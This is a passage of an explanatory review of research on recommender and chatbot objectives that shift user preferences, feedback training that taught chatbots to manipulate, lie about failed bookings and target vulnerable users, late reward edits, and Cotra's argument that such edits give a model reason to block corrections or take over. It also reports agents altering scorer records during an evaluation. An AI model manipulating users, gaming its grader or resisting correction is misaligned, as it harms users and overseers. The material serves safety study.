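Scoring everything by Bob's initial judgement protects him only if he is not yet a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his preferences. If he already is one, the best policy under this scoring is to keep showing him videos, even though he would drop the view after one step if left alone. If he lost it by chance, the system would show him another video to bring it back, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the reward model may not help, because Bob would repeat that he wants more videos.

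A therapy chatbot trained on what a patient initially wants might likewise keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts that the patient would otherwise have come to question. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the concern to society, where values also shift between generations or after sudden changes in circumstances. An assistant that closely follows a user's past preferences would become steadily less suitable.

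Maximising reward by a person's initial judgement can also lead them to abandon that judgement. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. An assistant that maximises reward by this initial judgement encourages him to become one. He then hates the life, rating it at −10 per step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because only his original ambition counts.

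Carroll and colleagues liken the initial judgement to Parfit's "present aim theory", which holds that people should act on their present aims without giving special weight to future ones. Parfit also considered evaluating a life as a whole, from no particular point in time, but concluded that this is not possible in practice because every evaluation is made at some time. A designer who wants one correct score for a person whose judgements change faces the same difficulty.

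### Why changing the horizon is not enough

In Bob's case, a short horizon removes the incentive to influence him under the moment-by-moment judgement, because two steps are too few to make up for the loss from the first video. Shorter horizons also rule out any influence that takes many steps. Carroll and colleagues proved a general result for deterministic settings with two reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than the system could ever achieve without it, a sufficiently long horizon always makes influence optimal.

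A longer horizon can instead steer a system away from clickbait. Suppose a misleading headline earns a reward of 8 from a trusting reader and an honest one earns 5, but after one misleading headline the reader loses trust and every later headline earns 1. With a horizon of one step, the system chooses the misleading headline. With a horizon of ten steps, it chooses honest headlines, because ten of them earn 50, while starting with a misleading one earns 8 + 9 × 1 = 17.

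Even then, the best plan is nine honest headlines followed by clickbait, for a total of 53. A system that looks two steps ahead and replans at every step avoids the clickbait, because it always puts it off until the next step.

YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon could also let a recommender discover how to addict its users, which a one-step system could not plan to do. Carroll and colleagues constructed an artificial case in which influence is optimal for every odd horizon and suboptimal for every even one.

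A system's horizon can also be hard to identify. A recommender may choose one video at a time but pick the one predicted to lead to the most viewing time over the whole session. If the company repeatedly retrains the predictor on the results, and the predictor is accurate enough, the recommender approaches the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, all of which have serious drawbacks. "Inaction" here means what would happen without the system.

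| Objective | Which judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Moment by moment | The person's view at each step | Can reward making the person easier to please |
| Final | The view at the end | Rewards any influence that ends in approval |
| Initial | The view at the start | Can lock in that view or leave the person miserable |
| Natural shifts | The views the person would have had without the system | Gives up on improving those views and can still make Derek a poet |
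| Constrained | The view at each step, but the system must leave the natural course of views unchanged | Often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic | The current view of the next step only | Still allows clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged | One view that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every view the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

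ParetoUD is the authors' own proposal for accepting some influence without deciding which version of the person is right. The "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy π passes if every reachable version of the person rates it at least as highly as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ

EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged by version θ. Among the policies that pass the test, the system chooses a Pareto-optimal one, meaning that any other passing policy that is better for one version is worse for another. The test never adds up scores from different versions, so the versions don't need to use the same scale. It extends Pettigrew's before-and-after test to cover influence over many steps.

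Taylor, for example, cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but they and the undecided Taylor all think that staying stuck is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career. For the original Bob, every video is 110 points worse than inaction, so the system must show none. Diana's trainer must leave her on the couch for the same reason.

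The test also requires a clear definition of inaction, which is difficult to give for a feed that always has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. They also assume that the designer knows every reward function the person could come to have and what would cause each change.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting the system's influence instead of giving every version of the person a veto. The designer compares the person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline policy, then limits both the total difference and how much it may grow in one step. This could let an educational assistant change a student's interests gradually. But a limit on the size of a change doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. If Diana's and Bob's preferences change by the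 same amount, the limit permits both changes or neither.

### Chatbots trained on simulated thumbs-up

These examples show what an ideal optimiser would do. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what a language model learns in practice. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, then trained on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from another language model.

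Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings:

- **Therapy:** Users wanted support for harmful urges such as drug use or violence. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- **Booking:** The booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded.
- **Advice:** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
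- **Politics:** The chatbot learned to agree strongly with users, even when their views were extreme.

The advice setting is closest to Bob's case. Users who tried the harmful activity enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot gained by changing what they did before the next rating. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic. The therapy and politics settings lasted only one turn and mostly rewarded the chatbot for exploiting what users already wanted. Results from these two settings are evidence that feedback training can produce manipulation, but not that it changes people's preferences.

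In another therapy experiment, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and behaved well with almost everyone else. Such a small group is enough because the chatbot can raise its average reward by treating them differently. If each user gives 1 for a reply they like and −1 for one they dislike, giving everyone good advice earns an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and giving everyone harmful encouragement earns −0.96. Giving each group what it likes earns 1, a small gain of 0.04 that doesn't reduce the reward from other users.

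Ordinary tests may miss such selective behaviour. After training with 2% vulnerable users, the chatbot's scores on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's. When asked to write out its reasoning, a chatbot trained with 10% vulnerable users almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

Two safeguards had limited success. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by mentioning bad weather at the destination. Training on the removed conversations as negative examples, much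 as Cursor did with broken tool calls, was not clearly better than discarding them.

Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. Conversations of up to ten turns did not lead to significantly more harm than those of one or two turns, but training on them was unstable, so this is weak evidence of what a better long-horizon method would learn.

### Evidence from real users

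Models trained on real reactions have shown milder problems. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes chatbots trained partly to earn "love" reactions. Users often gave these at the end of a conversation, and the chatbots learned to end conversations. They asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the original model, and the most heavily trained version sometimes answered gibberish with "Bye!" The paper suggests rewarding predicted love reactions only when a reply also scores highly for helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores together.

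*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in production, similarly found that users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but rewarded the final answer it made possible. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore scored long answers above clarifying questions, which is a failure of credit assignment. Users also tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery was common. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped using these predictions as a direct reward and used them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies. This probably weakens the incentive to please users but does not remove it.

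Other researchers have measured how people respond to manipulative models without training the models on feedback. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how much it changes people's beliefs and behaviour. A developer needs both measures because a model may try to manipulate people and fail.

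*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that some effects on people's behaviour persisted a week later. Appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects, and people recovered less after repeated exposure. Bob, by contrast, returns to his original state as soon as the videos stop. If real influence fades more slowly, a company that waits a week before asking for a rating may still be asking someone under its chatbot's influence.

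## Editing rewards long after the act: a proposal and the dispute over it

A company that waits a week before asking for a rating has nothing to train on in the meantime. It could instead assign a best-guess reward immediately, correct that reward whenever it learns more, and train the model again on the corrected record. This proposal came up in the discussion around Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), an essay on how ordinary training methods could lead to an AI takeover.

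In the essay, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex on human feedback across many kinds of task. If Magma discovers that Alex earned a good reward for something bad, it changes the reward to a large negative one. The broader proposal is to revise the rewards for ordinary work too.

Suppose Alex writes a program and gets a reward of 0.8 an hour later because the program passes its tests. After a month without faults, Magma raises the reward to 0.9. After a year, an engineer discovers that Alex falsified a test log, and the reward becomes −10.

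Training can proceed quickly on an initial estimate of the reward, which is later revised using more evidence. Scoring work long afterwards also trains a model to plan further ahead, which a company would want, and misconduct that takes a year to discover can still be penalised. Supporters expected companies to adopt the method by default because it would make models more capable and more likely to pass behavioural safety tests.

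### Old records and importance weights

In the simplest policy-gradient methods, each update is proportional to the reward. If the model had not changed since it wrote the program, Magma could complete the last correction with a second update for the difference, −10.9. But after a year of training, the current model might write a quite different program.

The standard remedy is an importance weight, which is the probability that the current policy would produce the recorded actions divided by the probability under the old policy. If the old version took an action 50% of the time and the current one takes it 25% of the time, each old record of that action counts half. For a text, the ratios of all the tokens multiply:

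w = (π_now / π_then for token 1) × (π_now / π_then for token 2) × …

If each ratio is 0.99, a 1,000-token answer has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. The correction of −10.9 then shrinks to about −0.0005.

A tiny weight is right if the current model would no longer falsify the log, because there is nothing left to correct. But the weight also shrinks if the model is just as likely to falsify a log as before, only in slightly different words. The correction would then barely affect the model.

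Other records get enormous weights. With a ratio of 1.01 per token, the weight after 1,000 tokens is about 21,000. If each token's ratio is instead 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability, the average weight is still 1, but the average squared weight is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, again about 21,000. By a common rule of thumb, 21,000 old records would then be worth about as much as one new record.

PPO limits the effect of each token's ratio separately, which prevents extreme weights but makes the correction for the change in policy inexact. One-step learning from a relabelled replay buffer, as in PEBBLE, avoids the long product of ratios but is slow to pass a late reward back to earlier actions.

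Magma could also train a reward model on the corrected records and use it to score fresh answers, which need no importance weights. The reward model would then have to detect, from the answer alone, what an engineer took a year to find out. It could not do this if a falsified log looked just like an honest one.

### Forecasters trained on resolved questions

Developers already use late labels to train models that forecast events. The model gives a single probability, and the label becomes available once the outcome is known. A common reward is the negative Brier score, −(f − z)², where f is the forecast and z is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% gets an average reward of −0.21, while a forecast of 100% gets −0.30. Luck affects each reward, but over many questions the model does best by giving the true probability.

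*LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) used outcomes only to rank forecasts. The model wrote pairs of forecasts with reasons, and training favoured the forecast closer to what happened. This made two 14-billion-parameter models 7–10% more accurate than both the original models and copies trained on randomised outcomes. The comparison with the copies shows that the gain came from the outcomes, not just from extra training on the subject. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used the Brier score directly as a reward, but gave the model a fixed set of information for each question.

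In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions whose answers were already known. The model was given only news published before a cutoff date and made four forecasts per question. A second language model, without access to those forecasts, determined what had happened. Each forecast's reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, a rule that favours honest probabilities. The training forecasts dated from July 2024 to January 2025, and the test forecasts from February 2025 onwards. The table shows results on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Calibration error measures how far stated probabilities differ from how often the events happen. Lower is better in both columns.

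| Model | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-235B, not trained this way | 0.211 | 0.191 |

A forecaster who always answered 50% would score 0.25, so the smaller model was almost useless before training. Afterwards it beat a model seven times its size.

In this design, the developers don't have to wait, because the events are already over. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to Cotra's setting by using events that had not happened yet. Each evening, an agent searched the web and forecast the answers to up to 500 questions due to resolve the next day. The program stored the full record of each forecast, filled in the reward the following evening and then trained the agent on the completed records. Over eight days, the accuracy, Brier scores and calibration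 of three small models generally improved.

On average, about 36% of the questions had no retrievable answer by the following evening, and the program discarded them. This is less risky than Cursor's decision to discard broken tool calls, because the agent can't make a question drop out of the data. But it leaves out events that take longer to report, and Han and colleagues describe learning from longer delays as an open problem. The agent also changes little in the day between forecast and answer, so their success is weak evidence about correcting a year-old record.

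### Leaked answers

When a model trains on questions about past events, it may have already read the answers in its original training, or it may find them online. If the answers to 10% of questions leak, the model's average Brier score improves by about 10%, even if it forecasts the rest no better than before. Worse, training rewards the searches that found the answers, which won't help the model forecast events that haven't happened.

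Turtel and colleagues used only events that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff and excluded articles without a clear publication date. Publication dates don't fully prevent leaks, since a web page can keep its original date after an update. The live questions in FutureWorld have no answers to leak, but the agent could still copy the odds from prediction markets.

*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, October 2026) combined past events with live searching. Its agent trained on more than 2,100 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with several layers of filters meant to block anything published after each question's cutoff. On 265 test questions, the agent scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. The saving is impressive, but the lead in accuracy adds up to only about half a point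 over all 265 questions, and one or two leaked answers could account for it.

Forecasting is also an unusually easy case for late rewards, because the outcome is final and the forecast rarely affects it. A model that runs a project for a year, however, can influence the result, the evidence about the result, and the people who later revise its reward.

### What late penalties could teach

Cotra's main objection rests on that influence. Suppose honest work receives a reward of 0.5 and falsified work receives 1, but Magma changes the 1 to −10 if it discovers the falsification. With a 20% chance of discovery, the average reward for falsifying is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2, which is lower than the 0.5 for honest work.

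A model that falsifies its work would keep the full reward of 1 if it could stop Magma from changing its rewards. Blocking the correction is therefore worth 2.2 to that model, more than four times the 0.5 it would gain by falsifying if nobody ever checked. A harsher penalty increases the incentive to block the correction, which is worth 20.2 when the penalty is −100.

Cotra expects late penalties to greatly reduce the misconduct that people can detect. But she argues that they also favour patience, because a model does best by avoiding anything humans might later punish, unless it can take over quickly enough to prevent the punishment. Developers would see fewer warning signs whether the model had become safer or only more careful. Her scenario, which she calls simplified, assumes a company that is racing to build the most powerful model it can and takes only basic precautions.

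Late edits could also extend the period a model cares about. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, even if they are spread over several transcripts. If a reward next year depends on how a whole project turns out, everything the model does on that project belongs to one episode. A model that seeks reward within an episode has little chance of taking over if the episode ends after one small task, but more if the episode covers its entire deployment. At the other extreme, MONA trains each action without any later reward.

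Redwood Research also speculates that a model that cared about reward no matter how late it came might help a future AI take over, expecting that AI to reward it retroactively. Any promise to edit its reward later, even from someone other than the developer, could influence such a model.

### Whether a model trained by reward values reward

These arguments mostly assume that the model pursues reward. Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training by reward need not produce such a model. Reward changes the network by strengthening whatever led to the rewarded action. A robot rewarded for opening a door may come to seek open doors rather than the number that the training program records.

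Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. The essay is about policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which Turner expected would not produce agents that mainly seek reward. If the essay is right, a model that had learned to avoid hurting people would not care whether Magma later changed a reward in its records. It might still resist the edits, because retraining could change what it cares about.

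Critics replied that training selects for high reward, so it should favour a model that pursues reward, which scores higher whenever completing the task and earning reward require different actions. Turner's defenders answered that selection for something doesn't necessarily produce a desire for it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet people mostly pursue other things. They added that when both kinds of model earn the same reward, training gives neither an advantage. Cotra responds in the *Appendices without specific countermeasures* that anyone who relies on training to miss a higher-scoring strategy is claiming to know a particular way in which training consistently falls short. She would want to see researchers correctly predict such failures many times before relying on one.

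Another reply doesn't require the model to value reward. Each edit strengthens whatever in the model led to work that people still approve of a year later. That could be a desire for the final reward, or a concern for something that produces it, such as software that keeps working. One sceptic in the discussion accepted that edits would make a model care about the longer term, but not that it would care about reward itself. This position seems stronger, but it doesn't remove the danger, because a model that cares about distant outcomes can also have reason to resist people who might interfere with those outcomes.

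Turner has since dropped one of the original arguments, that an agent would not learn about reward early enough in training to start pursuing it. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so it can strengthen ideas they already have. Since 2022, Turner has come to think direct pursuit of reward is more likely, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

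### Evidence on models and their graders

A model that aims to do the task well and one that aims for a good grade behave identically as long as the grader rewards good work. To separate them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their grader. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

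Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In coding tests that offered only a choice between two styles, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while its preference between other authorities changed comparatively little. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a second honesty test, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

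These results support both sides of the dispute over late edits. A model this sensitive to its grader might keep its promises if it expected a later audit to punish broken ones, but it would stay honest only as long as it expected the audit. The results don't settle Turner's question, because the study's definition of reward-seeking includes models that please the grader to reach some other goal.

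An incident in July 2026 provides evidence from outside a controlled experiment. OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt et al., 2026), their main motive seemed to be to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. They mistakenly expected a check that OpenAI had not built, and some tried to alter the records they thought the scorer would read. The report adds that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

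The agents' interest in the records behind their scores is close to what Cotra's argument predicts, though it lasted days rather than months. It doesn't prove that they valued reward for its own sake, because many of them had tasks that were impossible as set and may have understood a passing score as the task. The investigators also had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts.

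No experiment discussed here tested how models respond to the prospect of a later edit. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list that followed the study by Højmark and colleagues, includes the question of whether reward-seeking makes a model harder to align. Researchers could adapt the Højmark study's method to test late edits. One copy of a model would read documents saying that rewards are final, and another would read documents saying that developers revise them months later. If the second copy behaved more honestly but also interfered more often with the records of its work, the results would support both the case for late penalties and Cotra's worry.
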